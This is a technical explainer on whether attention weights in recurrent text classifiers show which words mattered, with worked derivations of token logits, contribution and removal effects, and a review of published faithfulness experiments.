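# Can attention weights show which tokens mattered when irrelevant tokens also predict the answer?

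## Attention weights and the claim that they show which words mattered

A text classifier is a program that sorts passages of text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or business and world news. Many classifiers are neural networks, which turn each word into a list of numbers, combine the lists through layers of arithmetic, and output a probability for each category. They are often accurate, but people can make little sense of the intermediate numbers, so it is hard to tell which words a given classification depended on.

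Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in 2014 as a component for machine translation, and it soon spread to classifiers. It assigns each position in the text a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to one. The network then takes an average in which positions with larger weights count for more. People began to read the weights as explanations. If "dreadful" had a weight of 0.6, for example, they concluded that the network classified the review as negative because of that word.

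Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights show which words mattered. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that, in the ordinary classifiers they trained, putting all the attention weight on one word could give nearly the same answer as the whole text. This was true of most words, including those irrelevant to the question. It is therefore unclear what a large weight on any one word could show.

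### The classifier

Jain and Wallace ran most of the experiments in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) on one small network. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), and Tutek and Šnajder kept that network's basic design, which makes the three sets of results easier to compare.

The input is a text of T tokens, each roughly a word or a punctuation mark. The network first looks up each token's embedding in a table. In Tutek and Šnajder's version, an embedding is a vector of 300 numbers. At this stage, "film" has the same vector wherever it occurs.

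The embeddings then go into an encoder, here a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that processes the text one token at a time and keeps a running vector, which it updates at each step from the new embedding and the previous vector. Learned multipliers called gates control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. "Bidirectional" means that one pass runs from left to right and another from right to left. The encoder joins the two results at each position into one hidden state per token, written h_t for the token at position t. Because the two passes together cover the whole text, the hidden state at "film" can carry information from any other word in the review.

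Next, a scoring function turns each hidden state h_t into a single number u_t. Jain and Wallace tried two common scoring functions. Additive scoring computes v · tanh(W₁h_t + W₂q), where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters. Scaled dot-product scoring computes h_t · q / √m, where m is the length of h_t. In both, q is a query vector, which in question answering would encode the question. A plain classifier has no question to encode, so in Tutek and Šnajder's dot-product version q is a learned parameter that is the same for every text.

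The softmax function converts the scores to attention weights:

α_t = exp(u_t) / (exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_T))

A text of three tokens with the scores 1, 0 and 0 would have the weights 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The network uses them to average the hidden states into one vector s, which stands for the whole text:

s = α_1h_1 + α_2h_2 + … + α_Th_T

The last layer, a linear decoder, turns this average into a prediction. It takes the dot product of s and a vector of learned coefficients w, then adds a constant b. The result, w · s + b, is called the logit and can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts a logit z into a probability between 0 and 1 for the positive class. A logit of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88, and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, so the sign of the logit determines which class the network picks.

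Training adjusts all of these parameters together, correcting only for wrong or low-confidence predictions of the whole text's label. Nobody specifies which words should get weight. That is part of the appeal, since the weights seem to be something the network learned on its own.

### Reading a heat map

Researchers usually present attention weights as a heat map, with each word of the text shaded according to its weight. In an example from Jain and Wallace, a film reviewer wonders after fifteen minutes whether to leave, sleep or keep watching, and ends up calling the film a waste of time. The network gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, a logit of about −4.6. Jain and Wallace write that it is tempting to conclude from the heat map that the word "waste" is largely responsible for this prediction.

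The practice continues in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026), which includes heat maps of attention weights for video game reviews. The weights are high for "stunning", "smooth" and "love" in a positive review, and for "terrible", "crashes" and "boring" in a negative one. The paper presents the weights as a way to find the words that the model emphasises when it predicts sentiment.

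It is reasonable to look at attention weights. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) points out that the weights link the input to the rest of the network, and that training sets them for the task that someone wants explained. Using them also requires no extra computation, because the network has to compute them anyway.

An attention weight applies to the hidden state at a word's position, and the reader of a heat map infers from it that the word mattered. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026), for example, describes the attention layer in the same steps as above and concludes that tokens with higher weights contribute more to the final representation. This would be nearly true of hidden states, though a long vector with a small weight can add more to an average than a short vector with a large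 one. For the claim to hold for words, each hidden state must also stand for the word at its own position.

Suppose a review reads "the film was a delight", and the network's right-to-left pass has carried the positive sentiment from "delight" back to the hidden state at "film". The network could put most of its attention on that hidden state and classify the review correctly. A heat map would then shade "film". Although the map would show the attention weights accurately, a reader would be wrong to conclude that the word "film" had made the review positive.

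Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), describes how people make this inference, taking the weight on a hidden state as the importance of the corresponding input word. He remarks that practitioners at first overlooked the mismatch between hidden states and words because the weights "passed the eye test". He also notes that no component of the network forces a hidden state to retain information about its own word. Other methods avoid this particular gap by scoring the input words directly, for instance by measuring how sensitive the output is to each word's embedding.

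In a more careful version of the claim, Tutek and Šnajder grant that each hidden state reflects the entire text, so a weight concerns the word in its context. This is reasonable where context only refines a word's meaning, as when "not" changes what "good" contributes. It helps much less with "film" above, where the hidden state holds mostly information from other words.

Attention weights also have no sign. A weight of 0.3 on "terrible" is the share of that token's hidden state in the average. It doesn't show whether the hidden state raised the logit, lowered it or hardly changed it. Readers infer the direction from what they know about the word "terrible", which may not match how the decoder uses the vector.

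### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

They illustrate the difference with a fictional system that shades words at random, choosing content words when the model's output is correct and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because they could infer from sensible-looking shading that the model was right. But the shading is unrelated to how the model reached its output, so the explanations for correct outputs are plausible but not at all faithful.

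Much of the support for attention heat maps is evidence that they look plausible to people. *BanglaSentNet* (2025), which describes a system for sentiment analysis in Bangla, is typical. In its example of a complaint about price, the words for "expensive" and "price" get the highest weights, 0.213 and 0.200, and it concludes that the model attends to relevant tokens in line with human intuition. The model may rely on those words, but any accurate classifier of price complaints has to use something in the text, and a reader could guess "expensive" without the heat map.

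The difference matters most where the model is wrong. In the results for the game reviews, precision on the negative class is 0.49, so about half of the reviews the network labels negative are positive. Someone who wants to fix that classifier needs to know what it relied on in those cases, even if the answer looks odd. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

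Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human labels, because people cannot see whether an explanation matches the model. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. This rule is hard to reconcile with Tutek and Šnajder's approach, which lets a human reader decide which words are relevant to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method is strictly faithful on every input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which texts. That seems the right standard for attention too, since a single misleading heat map is easy to construct and is weak evidence about the method as a whole.

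### The dispute since 2019

Jain and Wallace tested the common claim that attention weights show which words mattered and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations: in their recurrent classifiers, the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, and very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to parts of the method and replied that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. Tutek and Šnajder then proposed a condition that a model must meet for its weights to be trusted: when all attention lies on one token, the model should output a high probability only if that token is relevant to the decision. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey by Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) whose current version covers work up to 2025, still treats the wider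 question as under debate. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) does too, and adds that heat maps remain relevant in work on biomedical text.

### The six tasks

Most of the evidence on recurrent classifiers comes from the same six collections of English texts, each with two possible labels. The average lengths below come from Tutek and Šnajder, and the numbers of training texts come from Jain and Wallace, with the first label's count given first.

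| Task | Texts | Labels | Average length (tokens) | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | single sentences | negative / positive | 17 | 3,034 / 3,321 |
| AG News | news articles | world / business | 31 | 30,000 / 30,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | posts to online discussion groups | baseball / hockey | 164 | 716 / 710 |
| IMDB | film reviews | negative / positive | 234 | 12,500 / 12,500 |
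| Diabetes (MIMIC) | hospital discharge summaries | no diabetes / diabetes | 1,700 | 6,381 / 1,353 |
| Anemia (MIMIC) | hospital discharge summaries | acute / chronic | 1,927 | 1,847 / 3,251 |

MIMIC is a database of electronic health records, and its labels come from the diagnostic codes attached to each patient's summary. SST originally grades sentences from 1 to 5, but both teams dropped the neutral grade and merged the other four into two classes. Jain and Wallace give lengths of 179 tokens for IMDB and 2,188 for Anemia. Tutek and Šnajder used the same data split but report somewhat different lengths, so the two teams presumably prepared or counted the texts differently.

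What an attention weight means depends on the length of the text. If the network spread its attention evenly, each token would have a weight of about 0.06 in an average SST sentence and about 0.0005 in an average Anemia summary. A weight of 0.2 is therefore a little over three times an even share in the SST sentence and nearly four hundred times an even share in the Anemia summary.

The tasks also differ in how much of the text bears on the answer. One SST sentence that Tutek reproduces praises a film's "chiaroscuro of madness and light", and its verdict comes only in the last word, "astonishing". The sample Anemia summary opens with dates, the patient's sex and a list of allergies. In the Diabetes task, a very small number of tokens mark the positive class with high precision. Any change to the weights ruined Tutek and Šnajder's classifier, so they left this task out of their main tables.

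In all six datasets, each label applies to the whole text. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that most of the datasets have no human annotation of the words that justify the label. A researcher who wants to check whether a heat map highlights the right words must therefore first identify those words some other way.

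## The prediction a model makes from a single token

The classifier averages its hidden states and then decodes the average. Because both steps are linear, decoding each hidden state separately and then averaging the results gives exactly the same logit. Tutek and Šnajder use this fact to assign each token its own prediction, and their condition concerns these single-token predictions.

### From the average to the token

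The output logit is w · s + b, where s is the attention-weighted average of the hidden states. Writing the average out gives

z = w · (α_1h_1 + … + α_Th_T) + b

The dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so w can move inside the brackets:

z = α_1(w · h_1) + … + α_T(w · h_T) + b

The weights add up to one, so b is the same as α_1b + … + α_Tb. Each token can therefore take a share of the constant:

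z = α_1(w · h_1 + b) + … + α_T(w · h_T + b)

The expression in each bracket is a token logit, z_t = w · h_t + b, and the whole identity is

z = α_1z_1 + α_2z_2 + … + α_Tz_T

The second line requires a linear decoder. If the network applied a nonlinear layer to the average before producing the logit, as some models do, we could not move w inside the sum. The third line requires the weights to add up to one only because of the constant b. The equality would hold even with negative weights, but attention weights are never negative, so z is a true average and lies between the smallest and largest token logits.

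The hidden states also have to stay the same when the attention weights change. They do in this network because the encoder finishes before the scoring function starts, so replacing the trained attention weights with any others does not change the token logits.

If the researcher sets α_t to 1 for one token and to 0 for the rest, the average is h_t and the output logit is z_t. The output probability is then the sigmoid of z_t, which is the decoded probability p_t. The network would never produce this output on its own, since softmax gives every token a positive weight, but computing it takes only one extra dot product per token.

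p_t is the prediction for the word in context, not for the word by itself. The hidden state at "film" in a review differs from the one the network would produce if "film" were the whole text, because the encoder also draws on the review's other words.

The identity holds for logits but not for probabilities. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 0 and share the attention equally, the output logit is their average, 2, and the output probability is 0.88. The tokens' decoded probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, which average to 0.74.

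### Two classes and more than two

Some classifiers have one output logit per class. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* describes a network with a negative and a positive logit, which a softmax converts to probabilities. With two classes, this is equivalent to the single-logit model because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is a linear function of s. The derivation therefore holds with that difference in place of z.

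With three classes the identity still holds for each logit, but the probabilities decoded from single tokens are a less reliable guide to which tokens deserve attention. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three tokens and three possible outputs, the first of which is correct. The first token has the logits 0, 0, 0, the second 0, −10, 5, and the third 0, 5, −10. Attending only to the first token gives the correct output a probability of one third, and attending only to either of the others gives it less than 1%. Yet the best weights ignore the first token and split the attention equally between the other two. Their large scores for the wrong outputs mostly cancel, which leaves the logits 0, −2.5, −2.5 and gives the correct output a probability of 86%.

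With three or more classes, two tokens that each strongly predict a wrong answer can together produce the right one. This cannot happen with two classes, because the average of two negative logits is negative. Snell and colleagues think such cases are rare in real data, and all six tasks in the table above have two labels.

### The condition

Tutek and Šnajder write that, for attention weights to be faithful, p_t "should be high only on tokens which are decision-relevant".

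Tutek and Šnajder represent human judgement of relevance with an imagined oracle that sorts the words of each text into relevant and irrelevant ones. The oracle has to work text by text, since the same word can mean different things in different places. Its judgement can differ from what a model relies on. In one of their examples, a sentence from SST addresses readers who like "difficult" films, and every version of the network classifies it as negative. They attribute this to the single word "difficult", which a person would probably not count as a criticism here.

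"High" also needs interpretation, since they give no threshold. Taken literally, the sentence fits only texts that the model labels positive, because in a text it labels negative, the word responsible should have a *low* probability of the positive class. It is more sensible to use the probability of whichever class the model chose. An irrelevant token should then have a probability near 0.5, where its logit is near zero and the hidden state favours neither class. Tutek and Šnajder seem to have this in mind when they praise models that keep neutral words close to the decision boundary.

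The condition restricts the pair of encoder and decoder, which together determine how much a given attention weight could matter. It does not include the weights, so a network could meet it perfectly and still put nearly all of its attention on a comma.

By the identity, the network's output is an average of the tokens' decoded probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if the network outputs 0.9 for a class, at least one token must have a decoded probability of 0.9 or more. If the condition holds, that token is relevant. Averaging also cannot add up weak evidence. Ten tokens with decoded probabilities of 0.6 yield an output of 0.6, however the attention is distributed among them. If the network outputs a high probability that a review full of faint praise is positive, the encoder must have already combined the evidence, so that at least one hidden state decodes to a high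 probability.

### Two models with one heat map

Two hypothetical classifiers read "the film was truly dreadful" and output the probability that the review is negative. They have identical attention weights but different token logits.

| Token | Weight | Logit in A | Probability in A | Logit in B | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.50 |
| film | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
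| was | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.50 |
| truly | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| dreadful | 0.60 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The weighted sum of the logits is 2.03 in model A and 2.05 in model B, which gives output probabilities of 0.884 and 0.886. Someone who saw only the heat maps and the predictions could not tell the models apart, and would conclude that "dreadful" was responsible for the prediction in both.

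In model B, the attention weights give a fair description of which token mattered. The hidden states at "the" and "was" are exactly neutral, the one at "film" is nearly neutral, and the model makes a confident prediction only because most of the weight is on "dreadful". In model A, every hidden state yields the answer on its own, so the output would stay between 0.86 and 0.89 however the attention was distributed.

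Replacing the trained weights with uniform ones, 0.20 for each token, barely changes model A's output, from 0.88 to 0.87, but lowers model B's to 0.69. Moving weight δ from token i to token j changes the output logit by δ(z_j − z_i), so the weights affect the prediction only to the extent that the token logits differ. Moving all 0.60 from "dreadful" to "the" lowers the logit by 0.18 in model A and by 1.92 in model B, giving outputs of 0.86 and 0.53.

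A model like A can have such an uneven heat map even though all its tokens lead to the same answer, because the scoring function and the decoder have separate parameters and can use different features of the same hidden state. In Tutek and Šnajder's network, a hidden state is a list of 300 numbers, and the decoder reduces it to one, its dot product with w. Two hidden states can therefore get very different attention scores and still have nearly the same dot product with w. Tutek suggests in his thesis that attention weights may matter so little because the hidden states are very similar to one another. By the identity, it is enough for their dot products with w to be similar.

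### Ordinary models

Real classifiers look much like model A. Tutek and Šnajder plot the decoded probability of every token in a sentence from SST, for an ordinary network and one trained differently. In the ordinary network, most tokens have nearly the same probability as the final prediction. This plot covers only one sentence, and they chose the other examples in their appendix by hand from roughly the first 96 in the validation set, so the plots are best taken as illustrations.

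Averages over whole datasets are better evidence. Tutek and Šnajder average the decoded probability over the tokens of texts that the model classified correctly. They presumably mean the probability of the correct class, since on balanced data the probability of the positive class should average about 0.5 in almost any model. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages for additive scoring.

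| Task | Additive scoring | Dot-product scoring | Smallest possible share of tokens above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.712 | 0.693 | 42% |
| AG News | 0.887 | 0.862 | 77% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 0.687 | 62% |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 0.590 | 25% |
| Anemia | 0.568 | 0.542 | 14% |

The calculation favors the models by assuming that every irrelevant token has a decoded probability of exactly 0.5 and every relevant one has the maximum of 1. An average of 0.887 would then require 77% of the tokens to be relevant, or 24 of the 31 in an average AG News text. The required share would be higher if any relevant token were below 1 or any irrelevant token were below 0.5.

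The ordinary model almost certainly violates the condition on AG News, because three quarters of the tokens in a news item are unlikely to help a reader decide between world news and business. Articles, prepositions, punctuation marks and all the content words that could occur in either kind of story would have to fit into the remaining quarter. The figure for 20 Newsgroups, about 100 relevant tokens in a post of 164, is nearly as implausible.

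The numbers for the longer texts are weaker evidence. An IMDB review might well contain 59 relevant tokens out of 234, and a discharge summary might contain 260 out of 1,927. An average near 0.5 doesn't rule out that irrelevant tokens predict the answer in these models either, because a few of them could still have very high probabilities. The two scoring functions give similar results except on 20 Newsgroups, where the average drops from 0.811 to 0.687 with dot-product scoring. The decoder has the same form in both versions, so how a network learns to distribute attention seems to affect what its encoder puts into the hidden states.

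### Polarity scores and the lexical probe

Two other groups defined nearly the same quantity, but to understand how attention develops during training. Sun and Lu (2020) published their version, in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, in the same month as Tutek and Šnajder. They call w · h_t a token's polarity score and write the output as the attention-weighted sum of these scores. Their decoder has no constant, so the polarity score is the token logit without b. If b is 0.5, a token with a polarity score of zero has a decoded probability of 0.62, so it is not quite neutral.

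The more important difference is that Sun and Lu mainly analyse a classifier without an encoder, in which the hidden state is the word's embedding. The polarity score of "film" is therefore the same in every review, whatever the other words are. They label a word neutral if it occurs about equally often in positive and negative training texts. On SST, IMDB and 20 Newsgroups, neutral words generally end up with polarity scores around zero. Their explanation is that texts of the two classes push such a word's score in opposite directions during training, and the pushes roughly cancel.

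This is compatible with the averages for ordinary recurrent models, because those models have an LSTM between the embeddings and the attention. The two papers also define irrelevant words differently. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025), a theoretical analysis of a similar network without a recurrent encoder, follows Sun and Lu in defining a token as irrelevant if it occurs equally often with both labels. Under that definition, an actor's name that happened to appear mostly in favourable reviews would count as a positive token, though a human reader would hardly consider it a reason to classify the review as favourable.

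Snell and colleagues call their version the lexical probe. They first define it for translation, as the probability that the network assigns to the correct output word if it attends to only one input position. For a classifier with two labels, it is the probability of the correct label under the same restriction, again without a constant. The probe therefore depends on the text's true label, unlike the decoded probability, which depends only on the model.

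The following values are for a token with w · h_t = 1.5 in a model where b = 0.5, even though the two other groups would have trained the model without b.

| Quantity | Formula | Text with a positive label | Text with a negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token logit | w · h_t + b | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Decoded probability | sigmoid(w · h_t + b) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Polarity score | w · h_t | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lexical probe | sigmoid(w · h_t), or sigmoid(−w · h_t) if the label is negative | 0.82 | 0.18 |

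Snell and colleagues write that the polarity score equals β / (1 − β), where β is the lexical probe. By Sun and Lu's definition, it is the logarithm of that ratio, with the sign reversed for texts with a negative label. The slip doesn't affect the argument, but it matters when comparing numbers across the papers. The dependence on the label matters more in practice. When the model misclassifies a text, the tokens that caused the error have a low lexical probe but a high decoded probability for the predicted class.

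Snell and colleagues also interpret a high value differently. They assume, as an approximation, that each hidden state contains information only about its own word. Under that assumption, a high probe value at "film" in a favourable review would mean that the network had learned to associate the word "film" with favourable reviews. They report that almost all of their reviewers objected to the assumption. They acknowledge that information does spread between positions, but defend the approximation because it predicts how training goes. For Tutek and Šnajder, the same value would be a sign that the hidden state had picked up information from other words. We can't tell from the value alone which interpretation is right. Changing "delight" to "bore" elsewhere in the review would help, because the value at "film" should stay the same if it reflects only the word "film", and should fall if it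 came from "delight".

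## Three measures of importance and how attention relates to each

There are three ways to measure how much a word mattered. The first is to change the word and run the network again. The second is the word's term in the sum that makes up the output logit, and the third is the change in that logit when the word's hidden state is removed from the average. The second and third need only the attention weights and token logits from a single run. The three measures can give conflicting results for the same word in the same sentence, and the best-known experiments on attention did not all use the same one.

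### Contribution

Token j's contribution is α_jz_j, its term in the sum that gives the output logit. The contribution can be positive or negative, so a token can raise or lower the logit.

Both hypothetical classifiers put 60% of their attention on "dreadful" in "the film was truly dreadful". In model A, where every token logit is close to 2, "dreadful" contributes 0.60 × 2.1 = 1.26, or 62% of the output logit of 2.03. In model B, where only "dreadful" has a large logit, it contributes 0.60 × 3.2 = 1.92, or 94% of the output logit of 2.05.

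Many papers compute almost the same number as the contribution and call it "attention times gradient". The gradient here is the rate at which the output logit changes as α_j changes and everything else stays fixed. It equals w · h_j, which is the token logit without the constant b. Multiplying it by α_j gives the contribution minus the token's share of b.

### Removal effect

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a token's attention weight to zero, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and compare the new output with the old. They leave the other hidden states unchanged.

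The effect on the logit follows from the identity. Without token j, the remaining terms add up to z − α_jz_j and the remaining weights add up to 1 − α_j. Rescaling divides the first by the second, so the new logit is

z′ = (z − α_jz_j) / (1 − α_j)

The removal effect is the amount by which the logit falls:

z − z′ = [z(1 − α_j) − z + α_jz_j] / (1 − α_j) = α_j(z_j − z) / (1 − α_j)

For "dreadful" in model A this is 0.60 × (2.10 − 2.03) / 0.40 = 0.105, and in model B it is 0.60 × (3.20 − 2.05) / 0.40 = 1.725. The output probability falls from 0.88 to 0.87 in model A and from 0.89 to 0.58 in model B.

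Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights because the averaged vector would otherwise shrink towards zero as it never did during training. Without rescaling, the logit would fall by α_j(z_j − b), which is the contribution except for the constant b. The two measures therefore differ almost entirely because rescaling redistributes the removed token's attention to the other tokens.

Removal effects don't add up to the output logit. If we multiply each one by 1 − α_j, they add up to zero, because the weighted deviations from an average always cancel. So unless all the token logits are equal, every text has at least one token with a negative removal effect, even if every word supports the prediction. Removing that token makes the model more confident.

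### Replacing the word and encoding again

For the third measure, the researcher deletes or replaces the word itself and runs the whole network on the new text. The effect is again the difference between two output logits:

z − z* = (α_1z_1 + … + α_Tz_T) − (α*_1z*_1 + … + α*_Tz*_T)

The stars mark values for the changed text. These values can't be computed from the original weights and logits alone, because the encoder may produce a different hidden state at every position.

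Only this measure concerns the word itself rather than the hidden state at its position. Suppose all the logits in model A are near 2 because the encoder has copied information from "dreadful" to the other four positions. Replacing "dreadful" with "delightful" could then move all five logits to around −2, changing the output by about 4. Removing the hidden state at "dreadful" changes the output by only 0.105, because the other hidden states hold the same information.

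The measured effect depends on what replaces the word. Deleting the word shortens the text and can leave an ungrammatical sentence, substituting "delightful" reverses the meaning, and a placeholder token may have rarely appeared in training. A large effect could come from losing the original word or from the oddity of its replacement.

When each hidden state depends only on its own word, deleting a word is equivalent to removing its hidden state. The removal effect and the replacement effect differ in recurrent networks because the encoder mixes information across words.

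### Attention matches contribution best where removal changes least

Here are the two measures that we can compute from the logits, for every token.

| Token | Weight | Contribution in A | Removal effect in A | Contribution in B | Removal effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.012 | 0 | −0.108 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.014 | 0.01 | −0.217 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.012 | 0 | −0.108 |
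| truly | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.008 | 0.12 | −0.363 |
| dreadful | 0.60 | 1.26 | 0.105 | 1.92 | 1.725 |

In model A, the tokens' shares of the output logit are 4%, 9%, 4%, 20% and 62%, close to their attention weights. In model B, the attention weights understate the contribution of "dreadful" by a third and give 20% to words that contribute almost nothing.

A token's share of the output logit is α_jz_j / z, which equals its attention weight when z_j = z. If every token logit had the same value, the attention heat map would show each token's contribution exactly. But z_j − z would then be zero for every token, so removing any one of them would not change the output logit. This is the extreme case of irrelevant tokens predicting the answer, so attention matches contribution best in the models that most severely violate Tutek and Šnajder's condition.

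A researcher who measured faithfulness by how closely attention matches contribution would therefore rate model A above model B. For most purposes this rating would be wrong, because people look at a heat map to learn which words the prediction depended on, and in model A it depended on no particular hidden state. This is visible in the removal effect but not in the contribution.

However, the removal effect can be negative even for a token that favours the prediction. In model B, "truly" contributes 0.12 to the logit but has a removal effect of −0.36. Its hidden state decodes to a probability of 0.65 that the review is negative, which favours the prediction, but much less than the average does, so "truly" pulls the average down. It receives a fifth of the attention. Removing it shifts three quarters of that share to "dreadful", and the output probability rises from 0.89 to 0.92.

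So a negative removal effect doesn't show that a token is evidence for the other class. For that, we have to look at the sign of the token's logit, which depends on what we count as neutral.

### What counts as neutral

Both measures have the form α_j(z_j − c), where c is the logit of a neutral token. Setting c to zero gives the contribution. Setting it to z′, the output logit without the token, gives the removal effect, because z = α_jz_j + (1 − α_j)z′. Other choices of c can reverse the sign of a token's importance and change its rank.

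Tutek and Šnajder seem to treat a logit of zero as neutral, which is sensible when the two classes are about equally common. In the Diabetes task, only 17% of the training texts have the positive label, which corresponds to a logit of −1.55. A token with a logit of −1 has a decoded probability of 0.27. It counts against diabetes when measured from zero, but in favour when measured from the base rate, since it raises the probability from 17% to 27%. The base-rate logit is 0.57 for Anemia and 0.09 for SST, so the choice of neutral point hardly matters on SST.

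Another possible baseline is the average token in the text, which has a logit of 0.78 in model B. The table shows α_j(z_j − c) in that model for four values of the baseline c. The base rate assumes that 70% of the training reviews were negative.

| Token | Zero | Base rate (0.85) | Average token (0.78) | The other tokens (z′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −0.042 | −0.039 | −0.108 |
| film | 0.010 | −0.075 | −0.068 | −0.217 |
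| was | 0 | −0.042 | −0.039 | −0.108 |
| truly | 0.120 | −0.049 | −0.036 | −0.363 |
| dreadful | 1.920 | 1.412 | 1.452 | 1.725 |

"Dreadful" ranks first under all three measures, but "truly" drops from second to fourth when the baseline is the base rate, and to last when the baseline is the other tokens. When a token's logit is below the baseline, more attention makes its score more negative.

The baseline for the condition should not depend on the text being examined. In model A the average token has a logit of 1.92, so every token looks close to neutral relative to that average and the violation disappears. Averaging over a whole balanced dataset avoids this, because tokens from positive and negative texts roughly cancel. We could also average, across all the texts, over the words that occur equally often with both labels, which *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important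 Tokens* defines as irrelevant. On balanced data, either baseline would be near zero, and model A's tokens would differ clearly from it.

General-purpose explanation methods also involve a choice of baseline, though it is easy to overlook. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derive what two kinds of method compute for a classifier with one attention layer and a linear decoder. One is LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a placeholder token, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. For long texts without repeated words, LIME's score for a word is approximately one and a half times the difference between the word's contribution and that of a placeholder at the same position in a text made up only of placeholders. The placeholder is therefore the baseline, and a word whose contribution matched the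 placeholder's would score near zero. For this reason, Lopardo and colleagues recommend choosing the placeholder's embedding carefully.

They also derive the gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding. It has one term proportional to the attention weight and another that contains α_j(z_j − z), the numerator of the removal effect. Both LIME and the gradient therefore depend on how the decoder uses a token. If the decoder maps a token's vector to zero, LIME's leading term for that token is zero, even when the token gets so much attention that a heat map would show it as important.

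### Correlations with gradients and leave-one-out effects

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of how much each input word affects the output. For the leave-one-out measure, they deleted one word at a time, reran the whole network and recorded the absolute change in the output probability, which is the replacement effect without its sign. For the gradient measure, they calculated how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input word while keeping the attention weights fixed.

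They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each measure, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.34 means that about 67% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The table gives their average values for additive attention on the six tasks. The value before the slash is for texts predicted to have the first label, and the value after it is for texts predicted to have the second. The averaging network has no recurrent layer, so each hidden state is a transformed embedding of one word.

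| Task | Gradient, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

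In the recurrent network, attention correlates only modestly with both measures, and hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups. The correlation is statistically significant in every Diabetes and Anemia text, but Jain and Wallace attribute this to the length of the texts, since even a weak correlation can be significant when a text has many words.

The averaging network's high values result partly from its design. In that network, a word affects the output only through its own hidden state, and the gradient measure equals, apart from constant terms, the absolute contribution multiplied by a factor that is the same for every word. The attention weight is part of that product. In the recurrent network, a word affects the output through the hidden states at every position, so the weight at its own position is only one of many that matter.

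Leave-one-out shows a similar contrast, with a correlation with attention that is on average about 0.375 higher in the averaging network than in the recurrent one. Deleting a word from the averaging network is the same as removing its hidden state, so the correlation compares attention with the size of that removal's effect. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder, which lets any word influence any hidden state, causes the weaker correlation.

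τ counts every pair of words equally. Most words in a discharge summary are irrelevant and their order is mostly noise, so attention and leave-one-out might agree on the ten words that matter and still get a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, but reply that noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. That correlation is generally higher than either measure's correlation with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This is a fair reply to the claim that noise explains all of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle whether attention finds the few most important words, which is what people use heat maps for.

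Both measures concern input words, whereas *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) examines hidden states and is more favourable to attention. It compares the weights with the mutual information between each hidden state and the model's output, which is how much one reveals about the other. Of the models it covers, a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention seems best at giving larger weights to more informative hidden states. The two results are compatible, since attention can pick out informative hidden states even if those states don't represent the words at their positions. An informative hidden state may also be unnecessary. In model A, every hidden state reveals the answer, and removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

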